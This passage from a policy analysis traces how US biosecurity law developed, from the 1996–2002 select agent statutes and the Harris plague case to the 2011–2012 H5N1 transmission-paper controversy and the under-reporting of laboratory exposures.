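| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, section 511 | 24 April 1996 | 293–133, 91–8 | 401 after Tokyo, 371 after Oklahoma City | Transfer of listed agents |
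| USA PATRIOT Act, section 817 | 26 October 2001 | 357–66, 98–1 | 45 after September 11, 22 after news of the first anthrax case | Possession without a peaceful purpose, and possession by certain people |
| Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, title II | 12 June 2002 | 425–1, 98–0 | 274 after September 11, 251 after news of the first anthrax case | Possession, use and transfer of listed agents, with background checks |

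Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 and killed at least 13 people. On 19 April a truck bomb at a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, and the anthrax letters of that autumn infected 22 people and killed five. These attacks moved Congress to regulate pathogens, although only the letters involved one and nearly all the deaths had other causes.

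### Plague by mail order

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who inspected wells and tanks for a testing laboratory in Ohio, bought three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, from a supplier in Maryland. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, he paid $300 and used his employer's certification without permission. He kept asking the supplier about his order until its staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials in the glove compartment of his car.

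Harris told colleagues he was a white supremacist, and officers searching his home saw hand grenade triggers and detonating fuses. But he had broken no federal law by owning plague, as Robert Burnham, head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, later told Congress (Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*). A 1989 law made it a crime to hold a germ for use as a weapon, but possession alone didn't prove that purpose. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that the judge gave him 18 months' probation and ordered him to stop saying he worked for the CIA. Tests showed the samples had lost much of their potency.

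Harris hurt nobody, so his order was at most a near miss. The Federal Select Agent Program's official history, *Bioterrorism*, still presents section 511 as a direct result of the order. The dates suggest that it was only part of the cause. ProPublica's *Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996* records that a senator introduced the bill on 27 April 1995, eight days after the Oklahoma City bombing and before the police arrested Harris. Much of the bill dealt with death penalty appeals, money for terrorist groups and the removal of foreign suspects. The bombing had opened the policy window, and Harris gave Congress a biological problem small enough to fix in one section of a bill that would probably have passed without him.

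The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on shipping human pathogens on 6 March 1996, six weeks before the final Senate vote on the terrorism bill. By the closing debate, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Terrorism Prevention Act* (1996), members were arguing about other things, and Senator Joseph Biden tried to send the whole bill back so that negotiators could add wiretap powers. Because the pathogen provisions were in Section 511 of that bill, they did not need the separate floor time and majority that a stand-alone bill on plague samples would have required.

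### A gap that Congress left open

Section 511 required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the successor to HEW, to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. From 15 April 1997, anyone who sent or received one of about 40 listed agents had to register with CDC. People who already had the agents, or who grew them from natural sources, did not have to tell anyone.

Two years later a House subcommittee examined the results in a hearing, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999). About 120 facilities had registered, although officials had expected 200 to 300. CDC had made roughly a dozen inspections and had found safety so poor at one facility that it suspended all work there on a dangerous agent. Tom Bliley, the full committee's chairman, pointed out that a felon could lawfully keep Ebola virus in a garage unless the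 FBI could prove that he meant to use it as a weapon.

The Justice Department had a solution nearly ready. James Reynolds, who ran its terrorism section, listed five offences that the administration wanted to create:

- possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose
- handling one with conscious disregard for public safety
- possessing a select agent without registering
- possessing one as a "restricted" person, such as someone with a record of irresponsible conduct
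- staging a biological hoax

The warning signs were also getting worse. The FBI opened 37 cases involving weapons of mass destruction in 1996 and 181 in 1998, and 112 of the 1998 cases were biological. Many were anthrax hoaxes, but some suspects had real toxins. After Thomas Leahy shot his stepson in the face, the authorities found a makeshift laboratory in his basement. Field tests indicated that he had made ricin, a poison from castor beans. According to Burnham, prosecutors had no clear basis for a conviction until they found evidence that Leahy had turned a different poison into a weapon.

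The American Society for Microbiology, the largest organisation of the scientists concerned, with more than 40,000 members, was also on this side. It testified that it had helped pass section 511 and now supported extending the rules to possession. It wanted CDC to stay in charge and institutions, rather than individual scientists, to register. In 1977, Halvorson's coalition had likewise wanted the health department to keep control.

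Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat at the subcommittee's hearing, accepted the new criminal offenses but thought Congress should "leave the labs alone". He feared that inspections would turn CDC into a police force and damage its relations with researchers. CDC seems to have agreed. Stupak said its draft testimony had contained such objections until someone removed them the day before the hearing.

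Several members said they were glad to be discussing the subject calmly, before an attack. Roy Blunt hoped to avoid a "72-hour solution" later. The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, said that policy in this area had been "one of reaction to bad events, rather than pro-active thinking". Congress then passed no law on possession for more than two years, which supported his point.

The delay is good evidence for Kingdon's account. The problem was well documented, the proposal was nearly finished, and the main scientific society supported it, but these were not enough to get it enacted. The comparison with 2001 is imperfect, because in 1999 the offences were part of a crime bill that a Democratic president was sending to a Republican Congress, and the administration had not decided who would inspect laboratories. Still, an attack later produced a better legislative vehicle and made those disagreements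 easier to settle.

### Forty-five days in 2001

The Justice Department's next attempt took much less time. Its *Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001) is dated 19 September, eight days after the hijackings. The section on biological weapons would make it a crime to possess an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justified, bar certain people from having select agents, and require laboratories that held them to register. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, posted the document and complained that its depth proved the department had been keeping a "wish list". The group was largely right about the biological provisions, since Reynolds had described most of them in 1999.

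The sender had posted the first anthrax letters by 18 September, but officials did not announce the first case until 4 October. BioCentury's *Restricting access to ingredients for terror* (2001), an article in the biotechnology trade press, was already discussing the possession offence on 1 October, before the anthrax was publicly known. The Senate passed its version of the antiterrorism bill on 11 October and the House followed a day later. An aide to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, opened a letter full of spores on 15 October, three days after the House vote.

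The Justice Department wrote section 817 of the PATRIOT Act in response to September 11, using ideas that were older than both that attack and the anthrax letters. The letters may have discouraged anyone from removing the section. The official history correctly places the Act after the anthrax attacks, but that sequence is misleading as an explanation, at least for section 817.

Congress made a few changes to the draft. It had allowed possession only for protective, preventive and other peaceful purposes, and BioCentury had warned that the new restrictions could cover viruses that scientists use in gene therapy. Section 817 of the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) added "bona fide research" to the permitted purposes. The law also listed the restricted persons, who include people with a conviction or pending charge for a serious crime, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, foreigners in the country unlawfully,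 and most visitors from states that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Either offence carries up to ten years in prison.

Laboratory registration, the part Stupak had resisted, was dropped. The House quickly tried to restore it. On 23 October, the House took the *Bioterrorism Enforcement Act of 2001* from two committees and passed it under suspension of the rules, a shortcut that limits debate and forbids floor amendments but needs a two-thirds majority. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called *Germs, Toxins and Terror* on 6 November, eleven days after the president signed the PATRIOT Act.

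Registration finally became law in June 2002, and the anthrax letters probably had more to do with it. It was again part of a larger bill, which also covered medical stockpiles, imported food and drinking water. The bill also renewed the fees that drug companies pay towards the review of new medicines. Those fees were due to expire in September, so a legislator who delayed the bill risked letting them lapse. Only one legislator across both chambers voted against the final version.

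The 2002 Act required everyone who possessed, used or transferred a select agent to register, unless an exemption applied. It made individuals undergo a background check and told HHS and the Department of Agriculture to write binding safety and security rules, which took effect on 7 February 2003. CDC got the inspection job it had apparently not wanted in 1999. The Act also stopped agencies from disclosing much of what they knew about registered laboratories, and a note in the U.S. Code's *General Powers and Duties* backdates that restriction to 1996. Residents of Cambridge had won a municipal committee to oversee local research, but Congress gave neighbours less information when it treated the same kind of laboratory as a target for terrorists.

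### Enemies without a lobby

The bills of 1977 would have restrained university scientists, who organised against them. In 1996 and 2001 legislators meant to restrain white supremacists, felons, fugitives and foreign terrorists, and no association was going to testify on their behalf. Researchers had to accept some paperwork, but their main society had helped shape it, and the laws did not tell them what to study. Opponents of the PATRIOT Act concentrated on surveillance and detention.

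The Justice Department was also a different sort of policy entrepreneur from NIH. It had no laboratories to protect, and it needed criminal offences, which only Congress can create. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, terrorism moved part of the issue from the science agencies to officials who normally worked through statutes. This may explain why the response took the form of legislation, as well as why it came quickly.

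An attack can lead to new laws even when people suspect the wrong attacker. The anthrax letters included phrases such as "Death to America", and many people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had official permission to handle anthrax, and banning felons and fugitives from handling it would not have stopped him.

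Two members of Congress had come close to predicting this. Stupak told the 1999 hearing that the people who committed crimes with these agents had been laboratory staff attacking personal enemies, not terrorists. Gene Green of Texas observed that many people who misuse a pathogen have no criminal record until they do it, so background checks would miss them. The proposed offence of reckless handling would have applied to authorised scientists too, but only in extreme cases. Congress left it out of section 817 and did not add it in 2002. The ideas on Reynolds's list that succeeded in those two years were mostly for keeping the wrong people away from pathogens.

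After the FBI named Ivins, the government responded to the danger from insiders without a new statute. President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009. President Obama told the agencies in 2010 to single out the most dangerous agents, and a regulation of October 2012 set stricter security standards for them. This is weak evidence that Congress acts more readily against outsiders, because the 2002 Act had already given the agencies the powers they needed.

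Terrorism with a pathogen does not always lead to a law. In 1984 members of a cult in Oregon spread salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made hundreds of people ill. Health officials first blamed careless food handlers, and the cult's role was discovered about a year later. By then the outbreak was over, and the public had never experienced it as an attack. By Birkland's definition it was a weak candidate for a focusing event. Reynolds was still citing the case in 1999 as a reason to close gaps in the law.

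### Did the attacks change who advised Congress?

A shock could produce a statute by bringing new people and ideas into a field, or by making legislators listen to the people already in it. *From Panic to Policy* (Mizrahi, 2014), a doctoral dissertation at Washington State University, tests how far the policy community changed. It uses congressional hearings on chemical and biological terrorism from 1995 to 2006, a period that includes the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, and tracks who testified, how often, and which ideas they emphasised. The university has embargoed the full text until 2099, and the public abstract describes the design but not the results.

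The 1999 hearing suggests continuity in the debate over select agents. The Justice Department, the FBI, the CDC and the microbiologists had all taken positions before the attacks, and the laws of 2001 and 2002 contain much of what the Justice Department and the FBI wanted and the microbiologists had agreed to accept. One hearing can't show whether the same was true of the wider community working on chemical and biological terrorism.

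### The experiments themselves

The three statutes control who may hold certain organisms and how the holders must look after them, but they barely restrict which experiments a registered scientist may do. The regulations contain a narrow exception, which the Congressional Research Service lists as federal review of "restricted experiments". A laboratory needs approval before it gives a select agent resistance to a useful drug, or uses recombinant DNA to make the deadliest listed toxins. These experiments resemble the first group that Berg's committee asked scientists to put off in 1974.

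Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, points out that the rules also do not apply to research information, even if someone could use it to cause harm (Parker (2023), in *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards*). For example, a person barred from handling a virus may still read about how to make it more dangerous.

Two experiments gave Congress reasons to worry about pathogen research. Early in 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. In 2002, a team in New York State reported building infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The first result appeared before the anthrax letters and the second after them, in a period when bioterrorism was near the top of the national agenda.

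The problem went to a committee of the National Academies under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that should have extra review before they go ahead. They were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
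- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species that a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted to extend the review system that NIH had built for recombinant DNA and to leave publication decisions to scientists and journals. It did not propose a licensing law. It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government then created the NSABB, which began work in 2005. Congress later wrote the board into law, but only as a body that advises when the government asks.

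The president, the public mood and the fear of bioterrorism had barely changed between the Bioterrorism Act, which regulated possession, and the Fink report, which dealt with experiments. A general desire to do something about germs therefore can't explain why only possession got a statute. Several other differences might explain it, but their effects are hard to separate. The experiments had harmed only laboratory animals. The people a law would have restrained were respected scientists, many of whom believed that such work helped to defend the country. And the policy stream contained no finished bill, since the specialists who had thought hardest about the problem had recommended review by other scientists.

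The lack of a draft law on dangerous experiments probably mattered a great deal. Congress took its possession offence from a department that had spent years preparing one, and nobody in a similar position had prepared a bill on experiments. Even a ready bill might not have been enough. The microbiologists had supported rules on possession partly because those rules could spare legitimate research, which a law on the choice of experiments could not have done.

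Even the advice had little effect for some years. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a framework for overseeing research that others could misuse. Parker writes that the government did not act on it until 2012, and then only because two groups of scientists had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 back through the NSABB to the Fink report. All of those policies came from the executive branch.

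## How did two influenza papers open a policy window in 2011?

In 2011 two research groups, working separately, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. NIH had funded both projects. The manuscripts prompted the US government to adopt the kind of oversight that the NSABB had proposed in 2007.

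H5N1 was alarming because it killed so many of the people known to have caught it. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* counts 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013, 364 of them fatal. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry. It rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could ever do so easily. Researchers could not test that on people, so both groups used ferrets, the usual substitute, because influenza spreads among them much as it does among humans. The results suggested that H5N1 might become able to spread easily among people, but did not prove it, because a virus may behave differently in people than in ferrets. Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chairman, later pointed out that the experiments had also used relatively few animals.

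### A request to leave out the details

Fouchier described his results at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he called one step of the work "really, really stupid", and the talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States. Each group sent its paper to a foreign journal, Fouchier's to *Science* in the United States and Kawaoka's to *Nature* in Britain.

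The NSABB began reviewing the manuscripts in October at the government's request. Keim told senators the following spring that in November the members had unanimously opposed printing the papers as written, but had split over what to recommend instead (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Biological Security*, 2012). The majority wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board sent *Science* this advice in writing on 1 December, and the government made it public on the 20th. "I don't like to scare people," Keim said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, but he thought the worst cases were "just enormous".

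The government could only ask the journals to omit details, because a 1985 presidential directive keeps the results of fundamental research open unless an agency classifies them, and HHS had no authority over publishers. In 2005, HHS had failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper on botulinum toxin. Even so, both journals held the influenza papers back while the debate went on. One of Fouchier's co-authors said that the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its manuscript, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

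In January 2012 many leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary moratorium on experiments with modified H5N1 that could affect how it spreads. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded both projects, later said he had encouraged it. HHS announced that federal agencies would observe the pause too. The pause only loosely resembled the moratorium before Asilomar, to which some experts compared it. The influenza researchers stopped after the most disputed experiments were finished and written up, whereas Berg's committee had asked scientists to put off experiments they had not yet done.

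### The middle option disappears

Publishing the conclusions without the details would work only if people who needed the details, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was common in birds, could still get them. HHS promised to set up a secure way to share them. To do so, it would have had to decide who qualified, find someone to store the material, deter leaks and satisfy the export laws of several countries.

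A small group of experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February thought that keeping the results secret would do more harm than good. Under an international agreement, countries that supply samples of influenza viruses are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. A country that had supplied samples might see secrecy as a breach of that agreement and stop sending them. The group recommended publishing both papers in full, along with a plan for explaining them to the public.

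HHS said at first that it stood by the December advice. But on 29 February Fauci announced that the government would ask the NSABB to look again (Waters, *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*). HHS eventually gave up on restricted access for these two papers because it considered this infeasible.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on it, recalls the meeting in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Officials handed out the revised drafts in person because a foreign government considered one of them too dangerous to send by post or email. Redaction was no longer realistic, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them. Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, argued for publication.

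The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. Imperiale found the public health argument convincing but remembers sitting exhausted in an empty part of the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen if the decision turned out badly.

Intelligence officials had also given the board a classified briefing. Keim told the senators that many members came away thinking that full publication would not add much to the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably damage fragile international agreements on influenza. He thought the briefing strongly influenced the vote. He admitted that the members, mostly academic scientists, had to take it on faith because they could not see the evidence behind it.

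Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to NIH that the meeting had been biased towards "how to get out of this difficult situation". Keim conceded that the main scientific witnesses were the two investigators and a collaborator, who all had an interest in publication. He thought experienced scientists could allow for that, and noted that they had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Fauci rejected much of the letter, including its criticism of the briefing.

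The board never explained how much each consideration counted. It reversed its recommendation even though it said both papers still raised dual-use concerns. The revised papers and the authors' explanations reassured some members about the science, but the loss of redaction as a middle option probably mattered too. A member who had been content with redaction in November had to choose in March between two options that the board had rejected or never proposed.

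### What the two sides disagreed about

Part of the dispute was about what Fouchier had made. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority did not think the altered viruses were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, while the minority thought Fouchier's were. Fauci told the Senate that many people wrongly believed the ferrets infected through the air had died. Thomas Inglesby, a physician who ran a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, replied that the virus did kill ferrets when it was put into their windpipes, as natural H5N1 does. He saw no evidence that it would be milder in people.

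Supporters of the research said it had answered an important question, because governments could now plan for the possibility that H5N1 would adapt to spread among mammals. Health officials could watch for warning signs in wild viruses and choose better vaccines to stockpile. Fauci called nature "the most dangerous bioterrorist", since influenza viruses were constantly changing without help from scientists. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill*, reported a more general argument for openness from the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who said that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take up a problem afresh, and who would never see a restricted paper.

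Inglesby doubted that these benefits would come soon, because few laboratories analysed the genes of bird flu samples in real time, and the response to an outbreak in poultry was to kill the flock whatever mutations the virus had. He also thought vaccine makers could manage without the results. Fauci answered that NIH would fund very little if every project had to produce benefits quickly. Inglesby agreed about basic research in general, but said that supporters of this work had promised urgent practical benefits without making a compelling case for them.

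Seasonal influenza can infect a billion people in a year. A virus that spread as widely and killed 60 per cent of those infected, the death rate among confirmed H5N1 cases, would kill 600 million. That rate may be too high, because people with mild infections are less likely to be tested, but even a virus a hundred times less deadly would kill 6 million. Critics feared accidents as well as terrorism. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that in December the board had worried that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an escape more likely.

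Nobody had an accepted way to estimate how likely an escape or an attack was, or how much the research would reduce the harm of a natural pandemic, so experts could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. Inglesby's argument about near-term benefits seems stronger, since even the board's majority said that more research was needed to confirm those benefits. The research may still have been worth doing, because knowing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals had some value whether or not anyone could track particular mutations.

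### An export licence for a manuscript

Unlike the American government, the Dutch government had a law that could stop publication. European Union rules require a licence to export certain technology with military uses, including information about dangerous pathogens. Dutch officials decided that sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal counted as an export. The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier said this exemption covered his work. He also said that requiring a licence amounted to censorship.

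Fouchier threatened to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, as CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, according to GBH's *Bird Flu Scientist Has Applied for Permit to Export Research* (2012). Henk Bleker, the minister responsible, granted the licence for reasons that included the NSABB's advice and the US government's decision to follow it, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*.

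Erasmus then sued to overturn the licence requirement. A district court upheld it in September 2013, but in July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, reasoning that there had been nothing to decide because Erasmus already had its licence. There is therefore no final ruling on whether the work was basic research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in science and ethics, told The Trench that Fouchier had been inconsistent on this question, claiming that the work was fundamental but at other times describing it as a way to prevent bird flu. Van der Bruggen also said that most people assumed researchers would still need a licence for a similar paper.

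The licence requirement was regulation, step six on the seven-step scale, and well above anything that American officials did to the manuscripts. It applied quickly because the law already existed and officials only had to interpret it. But it did not change the outcome. The law required a decision but gave Bleker no better way to judge the risk, and he relied partly on the opinion of an American panel that had no regulatory power.

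American export law could have almost the opposite effect. It exempts fundamental research only if the government has not reserved the right to review the results for security before publication. If a grant included such a review, the university might lose the exemption and need licences even to share the work with foreign members of its own laboratory. Some universities refuse money on those terms. The Department of Homeland Security, which needed more secrecy, typically kept a right in its research contracts to object to publication. NIH did not know that the two projects had produced results of this kind until the researchers submitted their papers.

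### A trigger that could wait

The H5N1 papers fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event rather badly. They were unusual and revealed the possibility of serious harm, but they had injured nobody, and the risk extended to everyone who could catch influenza rather than to a particular community or place.

The papers most clearly fail the requirement that policymakers and the public learn of an event at virtually the same time. NIH had known about the projects since it agreed to fund them, although it did not know what the results would be. Conference participants and some journalists heard the results in September, and the NSABB was working on the manuscripts by October. Most people heard about the results later, when the controversy over publication had already begun. Officials therefore had time to ask for advice and prepare a position before the wider argument started, which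 would be impossible after an oil spill.

The controversy also lasted because the manuscripts could be held back. Attention to a disaster usually fades as the damage recedes, but each decision about the H5N1 papers led to another. The board advised against full publication, the WHO group disagreed, the board reversed itself and the Dutch government had to rule. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Much of the urgency ended once there was nothing left to withhold, which suggests that an unpublished paper can keep a policy window open for months and that publishing it helps to close the window.

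Because publication was the trigger, the question also changed from whether to do the research to whether to publish it. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, a senior Republican on the House science committee, wanted to know why anyone had done the research at all, but the NSABB's task was to advise on what the journals should print. By then the viruses existed, and refusing to publish would not have removed them from the laboratories. Reviewers can reject a proposed experiment, require a safer method or ask for stricter containment, but they have fewer choices when they first see the work as a finished paper, and most of those choices look like censorship.

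Local politicians in Cambridge could stop an experiment in their own city in 1976, but in 2012 the decisions were made mainly by the authors, a panel of experts and two editors. *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment and decided to publish in full. Its editors then ruled out redacting future papers or restricting them to selected readers. Journals had been screening papers for weapons potential since 2003, when editors adopted a voluntary policy while the government was considering compulsory rules. That policy gave journals a recognised role in biosecurity, though publishing research remained their main business.

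The publication process also set the timetable for the review. Keim said that the NSABB received the papers on a very tight schedule and that the review was too large for the time available. Almost everyone at the Senate hearing agreed that the government should assess such projects much earlier. Both critics and supporters of the experiments could accept this proposal, which was close to what the board had recommended in 2007.

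### A policy for funded research

On 28 March 2012, 99 days after HHS announced the request to redact, the White House science office issued a government-wide policy on dual-use research of concern. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins, all of them already select agents, and seven types of experiment similar to those in the Fink report. Agencies had to find any projects they funded that involved both a listed agent and a listed type of experiment, assess the risks, and agree with the researchers on how to reduce them, for example by changing the experiment, checking its progress more often or planning how to communicate the results. If these measures weren't enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

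The policy appeared at a convenient time, just before the NSABB met to reconsider the papers, and Keim named it as one of the changes since November. Members who were uneasy about publication could tell themselves that the government would catch the next such project sooner. HHS had already said in December that it was preparing a policy, so the controversy may have sped up work that was under way. But the timing was probably not a coincidence, given the five years of inaction after the 2007 report.

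Fauci's institute soon reported that its first search had found no projects of concern among 404 by its own scientists and ten among 381 at outside institutions. Seven of the ten were on influenza, and one each was on anthrax, plague and botulism. The short list made the policy easier for scientists to accept, but it also reflected how narrow the policy was. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the policy would catch another surprise like the Australian mousepox result, because mousepox was not among the agents it covered and the researchers had been trying to control pests.

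The moratorium ended in January 2013, a year after it began. In February HHS published a framework for deciding whether to fund proposals that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. The same month, the White House science office proposed a companion to the 2012 policy that would make universities and other institutions responsible for identifying and managing risky projects. The office issued the final version in 2014, about a month before the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

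All of these measures were funding conditions, at step five on the scale, and they barely applied to privately funded work. The proposed policy for institutions "strongly encouraged" those without federal funding to adopt similar rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

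### Why Congress left it to the agencies

Congress took some interest in the papers. On 1 March 2012 Sensenbrenner wrote to John Holdren, the president's science adviser, to ask why the NSABB had considered misuse only after the experiments were over (CIDRAP News, *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*, 2012). In April he wrote to Collins about the board's reversal and asked which officials had been involved in the new policy. According to KFF's *Congressman 'Dissatisfied' With Handling Of Controversial H5N1 Papers Calls For Cohesive Policy*, he was still dissatisfied in June and warned that the lack of a cohesive policy could require new laws, which researchers had been trying to avoid.

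The Senate committee held its hearing on 26 April, four weeks after the policy came out. Two of its 17 members attended, and one, Susan Collins, had to leave early for another meeting. Joseph Lieberman, the chairman, questioned four witnesses by himself, and the session lasted 90 minutes. At the end he asked them whether Congress should do more, including passing a law.

None of the panelists wanted legislation at that point. Inglesby, the panel's strongest critic of the experiments, knew of no legal or regulatory proposal that would substantially improve matters, and thought Congress should watch how the policy worked. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security suggested returning to Congress once the agencies had more experience. Lieberman said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *Committee Plumbs Policies for Publishing High Risk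 Scientific Research*, that the hearing had "reassured" him that the process for deciding on publication was satisfactory.

At the 1999 hearing on select agents, the Justice Department presented a list of criminal offences that only Congress could create. In 2012, by contrast, the executive branch presented a policy that it had already issued under its own powers. The NSABB had supplied much of the content, and the government could enforce the policy through its control of grants. In Kingdon's terms, the three streams met inside the executive branch, so the policy did not have to get through the decision window in Congress, where the recombinant DNA bills had failed.

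Legislators would also have struggled to decide what a bill should prohibit. Inspectors had found that both laboratories met or exceeded the safety standards, and nobody accused either group of breaking a rule. A law against experiments of this kind would have restrained scientists whose work NIH had chosen to fund and was still defending. Nobody had died from the experiments, so legislators could not promise to prevent another such death. An attack with an altered influenza virus might have overcome these obstacles, as the attacks of 2001 had helped overcome obstacles to legislation on the possession of pathogens.

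The Congressional Research Service set out the stronger options in March 2013. Congress could require a federal review before publication, license the researchers and laboratories, or confine the work to the most secure facilities. Canada had already moved experiments with transmissible H5N1 to biosafety level 4. Another option was to wait and see how the agencies' policies worked, which is what Congress did.

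## Why do laboratory exposures without casualties rarely change the law?

American laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024, about five a week, according to the latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program. A release is any event in which a pathogen or toxin gets past its first barrier or exposes a worker, such as a spill, a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. Of these, 231 exposed someone at work. Laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill. They also reported nine losses, mostly record-keeping errors, and no thefts.

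Most of these incidents happened outside the laboratories that people worry about. Organisations outside the programme, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, sent in 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. For example, a technician may work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent.

Reported incidents have increased a lot. HHS and USDA told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in the nearly four years from February 2003, and had confirmed only five releases. Official figures in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* show 193 reported releases in 2018 alone. The early and later reports don't count quite the same thing, and better reporting probably explains some of the rise. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of reports per year rose from 66 to 83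 for registered laboratories and from 127 to 190 for everyone else.

Few of these incidents become national news. The programme publishes totals without naming the laboratories, so a journalist has to find each incident some other way. It also states that since 2003 regulated work has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public. That wording leaves out workers who fell ill and survived, as one did at Texas A&M University in 2006.

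### Nobody to speak for the problem

After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups could bring the damage to Congress's attention. A laboratory exposure usually affects one frightened employee, who takes a course of antibiotics and may prefer that nobody finds out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, listed several reasons why people keep quiet: embarrassment, fear of punishment, the layers of supervisors between a worker and the safety office, and worry that bad publicity will cost the institution its grants (GAO 2009). Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because they have no serious consequences.

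Outside groups can take up the problem instead, but there have been few. The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin that monitored biodefence research, exposed the Texas A&M case. It suspended operations in February 2008, the same month the university agreed to pay a record fine.

### Who decides what comes out

According to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, CDC and the Department of Agriculture cite the secrecy rules in the 2002 Bioterrorism Act when they decline to say where all the high-containment laboratories are. In 2016 their oversight programme suspended four organisations and put five more on corrective plans but did not name them, whereas Britain posts its enforcement actions online.

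Some of this secrecy has a security rationale, because a list of laboratories and their weaknesses would help someone steal pathogens. But it also means that the laboratory and its regulator know about an exposure long before everyone else, which makes the exposure a weak candidate for a focusing event. When an incident becomes public, it's often months old and comes with a list of repairs.

State freedom of information laws sometimes give the public access to records that would otherwise stay secret. The Sunshine Project used Texas's law, which applied to Texas A&M because it is a public university. Such laws generally don't cover private companies or federal laboratories.

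### One laboratory's mistake

Inspectors visit one site and list what went wrong there, such as missed training sessions and faulty records. This suggests that the remedy is to fix that site. To argue that the system is at fault, someone has to add up the incidents across sites and compare the total with the amount of work being done.

In 2009 nobody could track laboratory exposures across the country. GAO had asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all the country's laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. None was, and none knew how many there were. Kingdon and O'Donovan both found that events can build on one another, but this is much less likely when nobody can see that they form a series.

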